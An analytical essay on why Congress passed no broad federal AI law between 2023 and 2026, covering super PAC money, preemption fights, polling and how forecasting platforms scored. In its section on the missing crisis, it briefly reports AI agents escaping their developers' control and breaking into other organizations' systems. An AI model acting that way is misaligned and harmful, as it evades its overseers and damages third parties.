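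Campaign spending is easier to trace. Two networks of super PACs took opposite sides in the 2026 midterms. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The table combines accounts from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
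|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Major backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife | Anthropic, which barred the use of its money on elections; its chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary in New York | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

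Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act. The writer Molly White, who tracks AI super PAC spending, puts the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Sledge, who analyzed federal records for The Intercept, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. By his count, 42% of that, or $21.3 million, went to the Bores race, slightly less than the sum of the figures in the table. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

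Both networks did poorly. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not replace him with an opponent of regulation. In the general election, Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most Republicans backed by either network in close races also lost, though Republicans did badly that year with or without AI money. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

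The advertisements show that the super PAC networks had little trust in AI as a campaign subject. Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, published by the investigative group Bellingcat. One ad praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA," and another praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior."

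I found no evidence that this money changed a vote in Congress, and the timing rules it out for the earlier cases. Leading the Future started in August 2025, after the 118th Congress had ended and a month after the Senate's 99–1 vote. Since then no broad AI bill has reached the floor of either chamber, so there are no votes to compare. The money could still have worked as a threat. Both networks copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish critics and reward allies, and a member who stays quiet to avoid being targeted leaves no record. But it is hard to explain why Trahan made the FRONTIER Act stricter after the election if the threat was working.

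Ordinary lobbying has a mixed record. The industry lost on the moratorium, and it is losing on chip exports. OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta endorsed the AI Safety Institute bill, which died anyway. Companies did better at softening texts, as with New York's RAISE Act and the testing period in Trump's 2026 order, where they had to persuade a single governor or president instead of two chambers. They may also have influenced which bills committee chairs ignored. Nobody can observe that directly, so the cases limit how much lobbying can explain without ruling it out.

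In his 2023 post for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond wrote that car dealers and restaurant franchises arguably had more power than Nvidia because they employ people in every congressional district. Data centers have since given the AI industry a presence in many more districts, but they have mostly generated opposition from voters.

### The 2024 election and competition with China

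Republicans won the presidency and the Senate in November 2024. If that was the main reason the predicted laws did not pass, bills should have been advancing before the election and stalled afterward, and measures aimed at China should have done better than safety rules.

The mood certainly changed. The R Street Institute contrasts two Senate hearings. At "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence," in May 2023, senators discussed new regulators and licenses. At "Winning the AI Race," in May 2025, Ted Cruz, who called the hearing, wanted to remove restraints on the industry. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023, complained that Republicans had become far more resistant to AI regulation, and added in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* that voices such as Josh Hawley's were being drowned out.

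The change of power probably stopped the modest bills of 2024. Schumer said Senate Republicans abandoned the talks after the election, and Cruz could expect to become chairman a few weeks later and write his own bill. Competition with China also explains which measures advanced, such as the investment limits in the 2025 defense law and the chip bills of 2026.

Republican control explains the missing broad law less well, because that effort was already failing. Schumer's group had published no bill text by November 2024, and House Republicans had rejected licenses and new agencies that June. Tech Brew (2025) noted in March 2025 that the betting odds on major federal AI legislation had looked unfavorable even before Republicans took control. That week Obernolte, a Republican, told a conference in Las Vegas that his task force had convinced him bipartisan consensus was "something that Congress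 is capable of," and the following year he was sponsoring binding rules for frontier developers. By then the White House had also returned to testing models. Republican control made a broad law less likely, but the party's position was less fixed than it seemed in early 2025.

Concern about China does not always favor companies. In 2025 it was an argument against regulating them, but in 2026 it became the reason for restricting what Nvidia and its suppliers could sell.

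### Relief from executive orders and state laws

Another theory is that Congress felt less need to act because the president and the states already had. It predicts that legislative work should slow after a major executive order or a wave of state laws, and that members should cite them as reasons to wait.

Biden's order does not fit the cases as an explanation, because Senate committees did most of their work on AI bills after he signed it. The one narrow AI measure that clearly succeeded, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, is evidence against blaming state laws. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) credits state efforts with helping the act, because dozens of states had debated and enacted similar laws in the five years before it. Congress therefore had working examples to copy, and members knew that the idea was popular at home. Advocates did worry about the effect of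 state laws, and the Center for AI Policy's *Congress Cannot Wait for Other Legislatures To Lead on AI* complained that Congress was leaving the hard work to California and other states.

State laws seem to have changed what Congress argued about more than whether it argued at all. They gave companies a reason to want a federal law and gave Obernolte and Trahan a template. They also gave safety groups something to protect, so those groups rejected federal rules that were in some respects stronger than the state ones. Because the groups could wait, state laws did relieve some of the pressure for a federal law. But this effect came from making a deal harder to reach, so it mostly belongs with the explanation about preemption.

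### The missing crisis

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible incident that pushes a problem up the agenda. Hammond's bet depended on such an event, like the pandemic in 2020, serving as "a starting pistol for Capitol Hill."

No event of that size happened during the 118th Congress, which is consistent with his theory but does not test it. The closest came in January 2024, when robocalls imitating Biden's voice with AI told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. Six months later, opponents still blocked Amy Klobuchar's bills on election deepfakes.

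The year 2026 was a better test. In the spring Anthropic restricted a model because of its hacking abilities, and in the summer AI agents escaped their developers' control and broke into other organizations' computer systems. These were serious incidents of roughly the type Hammond had in mind, and they changed the agenda. Trahan wrote that the spring announcement motivated her to support Obernolte's draft. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) described lawmakers from both parties proposing policies amid fears that developers were losing control of their models. Yet Congress passed no AI safety law before the election or in the month after it.

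Hammond's defenders could say that the incidents were too abstract. Members of Congress had no victim to invite to a hearing, unlike the sponsors of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and most voters' lives went on as before. On that reading, the theory predicts a law only after an event that kills people or disrupts daily life. Such an event is harder to forecast and a much more pessimistic basis for expecting a law.

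They could also say that the time was too short, which I think is the better defense. Congress is usually away in August and for most of October before an election. Its best-known crisis laws on business also took longer than pandemic relief. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounting became law almost eight months after Enron's bankruptcy in December 2001, and only after a second scandal, at WorldCom. The Dodd-Frank Act on banks took 22 months from the collapse of Lehman Brothers. Both laws regulated companies that could fight back, so they are better comparisons for an AI law than a relief package is. On those timetables, the incidents of 2026 could still produce a law in 2027 or 2028, but they do rule out the version of the theory in which Congress reacts within weeks.

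### What voters wanted, and how much

Polls help to explain why the incidents did not force a vote. Large majorities wanted regulation:

- In September 2026, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted the government to regulate AI.
- The same month, Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast.
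- A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October found that most voters thought Congress and the Trump administration were not taking AI's risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).
- In Iowa and Ohio, more than 70% of voters backed AI safety measures, as Stanciuc (2026), in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*, reported.

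How much they cared is less clear. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, and call the result an apparent mandate. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. NBC and CBS have shared an exit poll in past elections, so both reports may be based on the same poll.

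The Republican polling firm Cygnal got a very different answer. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But when the firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

Differences between the questions probably account for most of the gap. A voter can call several issues major factors, but has to choose when a pollster asks what mattered most. Data centers are also a local issue of land, noise and electric bills. Opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests that November, but those results are weak evidence of whether the same voters want audits of frontier models. According to CBS News, most Republicans opposed having a data center nearby but still voted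 mainly for Republican candidates.

Opinion looks like this when a majority agrees with a policy but few people would change their vote over it. A member of Congress could support AI regulation in a speech and let a bill die in committee without losing many votes. That was probably even more true in 2023 and 2024, before data centers became a campaign issue.

### Whether a broad law should have passed

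All six explanations treat the lack of a law as a failure, but some people think Congress was right not to pass one. The R Street Institute argues that AI affects nearly every part of the economy, so a single bill would attract so many disputes, over copyright, child safety, elections and other issues, that it would fail. It also argues that rules against hypothetical harms treat developers as guilty until proven innocent, and that Congress should proceed in small steps.

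Some events support this view. Colorado passed a broad law and replaced it before it took effect. Altman proposed a federal license in 2023 and called a similar idea disastrous two years later, so a statute built on his testimony might have lost its best-known supporter soon after it passed. But the California law and the FRONTIER Act still use the computing threshold from Biden's 2023 order, so at least that part of a 2023 statute would have lasted longer than critics of early regulation expected.

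The Center for AI Policy argued in January 2025 that inaction left the public dependent on companies' voluntary commitments, and that the European Union and South Korea had shown that regulation need not stop progress. Beier and MacCarthy (2026) argued in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* that only swift action by Congress could restore Americans' trust in AI. Their claim about trust is hard to check, but the incidents of 2026 strengthened the Center's argument about voluntary commitments, because they happened at companies that had made such commitments.

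I think R Street is right about laws that cover every use of AI but much less convincing about reporting and audit rules for a handful of developers. It also favored transparency, whistleblower protection, a defined role for CAISI and federal preemption for frontier models. Congress enacted none of these, so the outcome was poor even by R Street's standards.

Opponents who understood the proposals and disagreed with them blocked some of the bills, so procedure, money and bad luck do not explain every failure. Cruz and the House Republicans who met in June 2024 said they opposed new agencies and licenses because they thought them bad policy.

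### The cases against the explanations

In the table, "fits" means a case turned out as the explanation predicts, "partly" means only some of the details match, and "against" means the details point the other way. A dash marks a case that is not a useful test. These ratings are judgments, and several could reasonably be one step higher or lower. The dispute over preemption and lawsuits fits the cases best overall, but it can't explain what happened to the AI Safety Institute and CREATE AI bills, which the change of power explains better.

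| Case | Most bills fail | Preemption and lawsuits | Lobbying and money | 2024 election and China | Relief from orders and state laws | No crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy bills, 2022 and 2024 (failed) | Partly | Fits | Partly | – | – | – |
| Schumer's broad legislation, 2023–24 (no bill text) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Against | Against | Fits |
| AI Safety Institute and CREATE AI bills, 2024 (failed) | Partly | Against | Against | Fits | Against | Partly |
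| Attempts to block state AI laws, 2025 (failed) | – | Fits | Against | Against | – | – |
| Great American AI Act and FRONTIER Act, 2026 (not passed) | Partly | Fits | Partly | Partly | Partly | Against |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 (passed) | – | Fits | Partly | Against | Against | Partly |
| Chip export bills, 2026 (likely to pass) | – | Fits | Against | Fits | Against | Partly |

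## How the forecasts scored, and lessons for predicting AI policy

Like Hammond and Brodey, forecasters answering public questions on six platforms from 2023 to 2026 made numerical predictions about federal AI law. On Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, people submit probabilities and the site combines them. On Manifold they trade with play money, and on Kalshi and Polymarket with real money. A contract that costs 6 cents and pays $1 if an event happens implies a chance of about 6%.

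Congress passed no broad AI law, so forecasters who gave low probabilities scored well. Comparing scores is less useful than comparing how early forecasters lowered their probabilities and what they thought would count as a law.

### From 65% to 1% in a year

Forecasters began answering Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* (2024) on October 30, 2024, with a deadline of January 1, 2026. In late January 2025, 25 of them put the chance of passage at 65%, with a range of 49% to 90%. By then Republicans had won both chambers, negotiators had dropped the AI bills from the year-end deals, and Trump had repealed Biden's AI order. But the press had been hopeful, as in Time's December article *Congress may finally take on AI in 2025. Here's what to expect* (2024).

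RAND, a research organization, opened a similar question in the spring of 2025. Its crowd put the chance at about 4% on May 1 and 1% by July 17, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. Metaculus' estimate was down to 5% on August 18, according to its *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025). In late November, while Republican leaders were still trying to add preemption to the defense bill, Kalshi's traders put the chance at 6%, according to Quiver Quantitative, a financial data site.

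| Date in 2025 | Metaculus | RAND | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | 65% | Not yet open | – |
| May 1 | – | About 4% | – |
| July 17 | – | 1% | – |
| August 18 | 5% | – | – |
| Late November | – | – | 6% |
| Last estimate of the year | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Metaculus' estimate fell partly because less time remained before the deadline. If the January forecasters thought a law equally likely to pass in each of the remaining eleven months, their 65% estimate implied a chance of about 9% a month. On that assumption, the estimate should have fallen to about 53% by May 1 and 35% by August 18. The actual figures were about 4% for RAND on May 1 and 5% for Metaculus on August 18. Congress also passes many of its bills in December, so the passage of time alone should have lowered the estimate even more slowly, and most of the drop must have had another cause.

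One possible explanation is that the number of Metaculus forecasters grew from 25 to 126. Metaculus' estimate is roughly the middle forecast, so a hundred pessimistic newcomers could have pulled it close to 1% even if none of the original 25 had changed their minds. The published totals do not show how much of the change came from newcomers and how much from revised forecasts. Either way, the wide spread of forecasts among so few people was a reason to give the 65% little weight at the time.

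The question's wording may also have affected the January forecasts. The Senate had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in December 2024, and some forecasters may have expected a law like that to count as "AI regulation." Trump signed the act in May, yet Metaculus' estimate was 5% in August, so forecasters must have concluded by then that it did not count. The question almost certainly resolved No, because the act did not count and Congress passed nothing broader in the remaining months. By the summer, the Metaculus and RAND crowds were forecasting much the same event, and they largely agreed.

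### How the rules treated the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The RAND Forecasting Initiative wrote unusually careful resolution criteria, the rules that settle a forecasting question as yes or no, for *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes*. To count, a bill had to name AI explicitly, create binding requirements such as safety standards, prohibited uses or enforceable compliance rules, and target AI's capabilities, processes or risks rather than technology in general. Research funding, studies, definitions of AI and executive orders did not qualify.

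The TAKE IT DOWN Act nearly meets this test. Its text mentions AI, and it contains a prohibition and an enforcement mechanism. It fails the last requirement because it punishes the publication of an image, including a real photograph, whatever tool made it. The question's background text, which RAND's staff wrote after both chambers had passed the bill, removed most of the doubt by saying that the act deals with the publication of content and so does not directly regulate AI systems. Forecasters therefore knew that the AI measure most likely to become law would not count.

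The question's title covers laws that authorize regulation, but its criteria mention only bills that regulate. If Congress had only given an agency the power to write AI rules, the staff would have had to decide whether that counted by the "spirit" of the question.

Kalshi's rules were narrower. Under Kalshi's *AILEGISLATION*, a law had to restrict products that use large language models by forbidding their creation, limiting their training, barring certain uses, or restricting trade in them with foreigners. But the summary in Kalshi's *AI regulation becomes federal law this year?* referred only to a bill "regulating AI." After Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, Robinhood, a brokerage that resells the contract, explained in *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* that the contract had not paid out because the act covers only the publication of forged images. It added that a ban on creating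 such images with large language models would have counted.

Polymarket's list of qualifying provisions, reproduced by the data site Struct, covered bans on releasing a model, limits on training, restrictions on use, and requirements for human oversight. The question drew 499 traders, by Struct's count, and resolved No, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*. The defense law signed in December 2025 arguably came close to qualifying, because it banned the Defense Department from using DeepSeek's models, which a literal reader could call a restriction on use. The last Yes contracts sold for a tenth of a cent, so traders thought a Yes resolution very unlikely.

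| Platform | What a law had to do | Whether the TAKE IT DOWN Act counted |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Regulate AI systems or their development with binding requirements | No |
| Kalshi | Restrict products that use large language models | No |
| Polymarket | Ban or restrict AI models, their training or their use, or require human oversight | No |
| Manifold, one option in a list of possible laws | Restrict pornographic deepfakes | Probably, but the option was still open in October 2025 |

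The last row comes from Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*. In April 2025, traders put a 75% chance on restrictions on pornographic deepfakes by January 3, 2027. Trump signed such a law the next month, so the price should have risen to nearly 100%, but by October it had fallen to 43%. The market had 21 traders and its creator had made no decision, so the price was no longer useful as a forecast.

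### Scoring a few of them

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0, so lower is better. Metaculus' January estimate of 65% scored (0.65 − 0)² = 0.4225. This is worse than a 50% forecast, which always scores 0.25.

In September 2024, Manifold traders gave a 45% chance that by the end of 2025 the United States would make it illegal to publish frontier models with dangerous capabilities, according to the related questions listed in Manifold's *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models*.

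The other is Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023), which opened the day after Altman proposed licenses to the Senate. A user copied it to Manifold under the same title. Around the start of 2025, 43 forecasters on Metaculus gave it a 10% chance and 20 traders on Manifold gave it 21%. Neither government had required a license by the deadline.

| Forecast | Chance of Yes | Brier score |
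|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, federal AI bill, late January 2025 | 65% | 0.4225 |
| Manifold, ban on publishing dangerous models, September 2024 | 45% | 0.2025 |
| Manifold, licenses, around January 2025 | 21% | 0.0441 |
| Metaculus, licenses, around January 2025 | 10% | 0.0100 |
| Metaculus, federal AI bill, August 2025 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| RAND, substantive AI law, May 2025 | About 4% | 0.0016 |
| RAND, substantive AI law, final | 1% | 0.0001 |

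The two license forecasts are the fairest comparison because they answered the same question at close to the same time. Most of the other rows differ in both question and date, and a forecast is much easier to make in December than in January. Because the score squares each error, one bad miss also outweighs many small gains in precision. Moving from 5% to 1% improved a forecaster's score by only 0.0024, while the January crowd's estimate worsened its score by more than 0.4. The table is therefore weak evidence on whether RAND's forecasters were better than Metaculus's, since RAND had no question open in January.

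Manifold advertises that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. That may hold across thousands of questions, but it does not apply to a market where almost nobody trades.

### Four traders and a ladder of dates

Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* shows how misleading a thinly traded market can be. It covers laws with safety requirements strong enough to stop a model's training or release. An executive order also counts if the other party leaves it in place for 100 days after taking the White House. By April 2025, only four people had traded, for a total of 121 units of play money. Their prices implied a 34% chance of a law in force by the start of 2026, 49% by the start of 2027 and 64% by the start of 2028.

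Prices like these contain a forecast for each year. The chance that a law arrives during 2026, if none has arrived before, is the increase between the two dates divided by the chance that the question is still open:

(0.49 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.15 / 0.66 ≈ 23%

For 2027 the same calculation gives 0.15 / 0.51, or about 29%. These traders apparently thought that each year had a substantial and rising chance of producing a law. But they gave 69% for a law by the start of 2029 and only 66% by the start of 2030, which implies a negative chance for 2029. They also priced "by the start of 2031" at 71% and "after 2030 or never" at 34%, which add up to 105% instead of 100%.

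The prices had not moved by December 2025, when traders elsewhere put the chance of a comparable law at 1% or less. Betting against a law passing by January would have been an easy win, but the market held so little money that the profit would have been tiny. Once 2025 ended without a law, even someone who accepted the yearly figures should have cut the chance of a law by the start of 2027 from 49% to 23%, and by the start of 2028 from 64% to 45%.

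Other Manifold forecasts also became outdated. In September 2024, traders gave an 82% chance that the United States would require testing of frontier models by 2028. The figure was still 82% in early 2026, after Trump had won the election and repealed Biden's order.

### The moratorium and the order against state laws

Forecasters on three platforms answered questions about the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws, but the questions differed on what would count. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) counted a moratorium of any length, including one tied to federal money. Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) required at least five years. Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* required ten years, with exceptions that its creator added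 as the Senate rewrote the text.

By late June, the Manifold market's creator had said that a penalty of $500 million per state or less would not count as a ban, but that $40 billion per state might. The broadband program at issue averaged about $850 million per state, between the two figures. If the Senate had passed the five-year compromise between Cruz and Blackburn, Good Judgment Open would have had to resolve its question Yes, Metaculus probably would have too, and the Manifold market, which had 100 traders, might have been cancelled.

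The published estimates were only 3% on Good Judgment Open and 0.1% on Metaculus, but they are poor evidence of foresight. Metaculus opened its question on June 30, hours before the Senate's 99–1 vote, and only 19 people took part. The vote came less than four weeks after Good Judgment Open's question opened, and its 3% estimate had not changed for a month, so that estimate probably dates from after the vote. On June 30, opponents of the ban thought they were about to lose. A forecaster who said 40% that day would have scored 0.16, much worse than one who said 1% two days later, but may have had better judgment.

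One trader on Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* correctly predicted that the provision would fail, but for the wrong reason. The trader argued in the comments that people betting on Yes had ignored the Byrd rule, and that the Senate would in effect have to end the filibuster to pass the provision. But the Parliamentarian approved a version tied to broadband grants, and it was Republican senators and governors, rather than the Byrd rule, who stopped it.

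Forecasters also predicted what Trump would do without Congress. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the industry, predicted in 2025 that Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump signed an order on state AI laws within two months, in December. State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* called the prediction partially resolved and conceded that the order "litigates rather than bans." State of AI planned to give the prediction a final grade in October 2026. The administration's lawsuits had not reached the Supreme Court by December, so the prediction about the Court had not come true within a year.

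The prediction required both an order and an adverse ruling, so even a forecaster who gave the order 80% and the ruling 20% should have given the full prediction 16%. It was also wrong about the question the Court would face. The order told the Justice Department to sue states, so a case that reached the justices would mainly test whether a state's law was constitutional.

### Questions still open in December 2026

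Kalshi and Polymarket repeated their questions for 2026. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* showed a 32% chance on Kalshi in March, and ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* showed 17% on June 3. The second contract had only $31 in trades over the previous day, so a small purchase could have moved the price. Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* showed that Polymarket's version had drawn 597 traders by June.

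The chip export bills could become law with the defense bill before these contracts expire. They probably would not trigger Kalshi's payout, because the contract's rules on exports cover AI software and companies, not hardware such as chips. News reports could therefore be right that Congress restricted AI exports even if the contract settles at No.

Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* has broader rules, under which an executive order also counts if it puts a new safety requirement on private AI developers. Its 34 traders gave it a 26% chance in May. Trump's June order on testing frontier models is voluntary, so it should not count. Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* counts only a statute or a final federal regulation, and seven traders gave it a 35% chance in June. Its AI-written background text says that export-control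 directives like the one the Commerce Department sent Anthropic on June 12 do not count.

### Lessons for the next forecast

Forecasters should write down which laws would count, and in which jurisdictions, before choosing a probability. The TAKE IT DOWN Act was the main AI law of its Congress, but on the strictest definitions it was not an AI law. In his 2023 post for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond cited a 75% chance on Metaculus that laws would soon require AI systems to reveal that they are AI. As he noted, the figure was so high because the European Union's law would count, so it was not a forecast about Congress.

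Base rates help only if they match the question. The share of all bills that become law is a poor guide to the chance of a broad AI law, so it is better to count how often Congress has passed one. It passed none in the eight years from 2017 to 2024. Laplace's standard rule for events that have never happened adds one imagined success and one imagined failure to the record, which gives 1/10, or 10%, for the next year. Counting only 2023 and 2024 gives 1/4, or 25%. Both figures are rough, but either would have scored better than the 65% that forecasters gave in January 2025.

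Political attention is a weak sign of progress toward a law. Schumer's forums were the clearest case. Mintz's *Senate Passes AI Deepfake Bill, as Congress Considers AI Legislation* (2025) counted 13 AI bills in the new Congress by February 2025, and only the TAKE IT DOWN Act had advanced. Prediction markets also mistook attention for progress. In May 2026 an automated trader in the Manifold market on AI safety laws and orders raised its estimate from 12% to 45%, mainly because the White House was studying a plan to vet new models. Less than a month later, Trump signed an order that made the testing voluntary.

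Asking which bill will carry a measure gives a forecaster something specific to check. In November 2025, while Republican leaders were trying to put preemption in the defense bill, six traders on Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* put the chance at 38%. By March 2026 that attempt had failed and the probability was 24%. By contrast, the Armed Services chairman had agreed by July 2026 to include the chip bills in his own package.

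A similar test applies to regulations. A commenter on the Mythos market argued that a final rule by December would need a proposal already open for public comment in June. The commenter saw no such proposal, and put the chance of a statute in an election year at about 3%.

Executive orders, state laws and narrow federal laws need separate forecasts. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a federal AI bill a 5% chance of passing that year, but gave a 35% chance to a law, regulation or order requiring safety checks by January 2029. Much of the gap is due to the later deadline, and some to the president's ability to act alone. A proposal's breadth matters as much. In April 2025, Manifold traders gave restrictions on pornographic deepfakes a 75% chance, but limits on large models only 13%. The law firm Steptoe's (2026) list, which covers selected topics, showed the TAKE IT DOWN Act as the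 only AI law enacted as of August 2026.

An election can decide a policy's fate before anyone debates the policy itself. Metaculus asked whether the reporting requirements for powerful models would still be in place at the end of 2025 if Trump won. The Republican platform had promised to repeal the Biden order that imposed them, so the answer depended mostly on the election. Yet in November 2025, ten months after Trump cancelled the order, 43 forecasters in Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025) still gave the requirements a 5% chance of being in place at the end of the year, and a group of 106 that included automated forecasters gave them 15%.

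The same approach works for the next Congress. A frontier AI bill would have to pass a Democratic House, get 60 votes in a Senate where Democrats will hold 56 seats, and win Trump's signature. If the chances of these steps were 80%, 50% and 40% (invented figures, each assuming the previous step has succeeded), the bill would have a 16% chance of becoming law. A forecaster who disagrees can say which figure they would change.

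### What so few cases can teach

Most of these questions had the same answer for the same reasons. If ten questions all depend on whether Congress passes a broad AI law, ten correct No's are little more evidence of skill than one. One miss also doesn't prove that the January 2025 forecasters were careless, since events with a 65% chance fail to happen about a third of the time. According to Fortune (2026), Kalshi says that events its traders price at 60% happen nearly 60% of the time. Testing a claim like that takes many unrelated questions, and there are only a few about federal AI law.

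The prices also have limits as evidence. Kalshi bars people with material nonpublic information from trading, which excludes the staff who know whether a chairman has agreed to add a clause. Forecasts also often come from small groups. At a 2023 workshop on AI policy that Metaculus ran with the Future of Life Institute, an average of five or six people answered each question, and the organizers warned readers not to treat the results as fully authoritative.

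The best forecast is not always close to zero, either. Suppose there are ten questions, nine about broad laws that fail and one about the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Answering 1% to all ten gives an average Brier score of 0.098, because the question about the TAKE IT DOWN Act alone scores 0.98. Answering 10% to all ten gives 0.09, which is slightly better. The record also includes no AI incident that killed many people or disrupted daily life, so it cannot show how Congress would respond to one. A forecaster who expects such an event within a few years has reason to go above the base rate, but should estimate the probability of the event separately.
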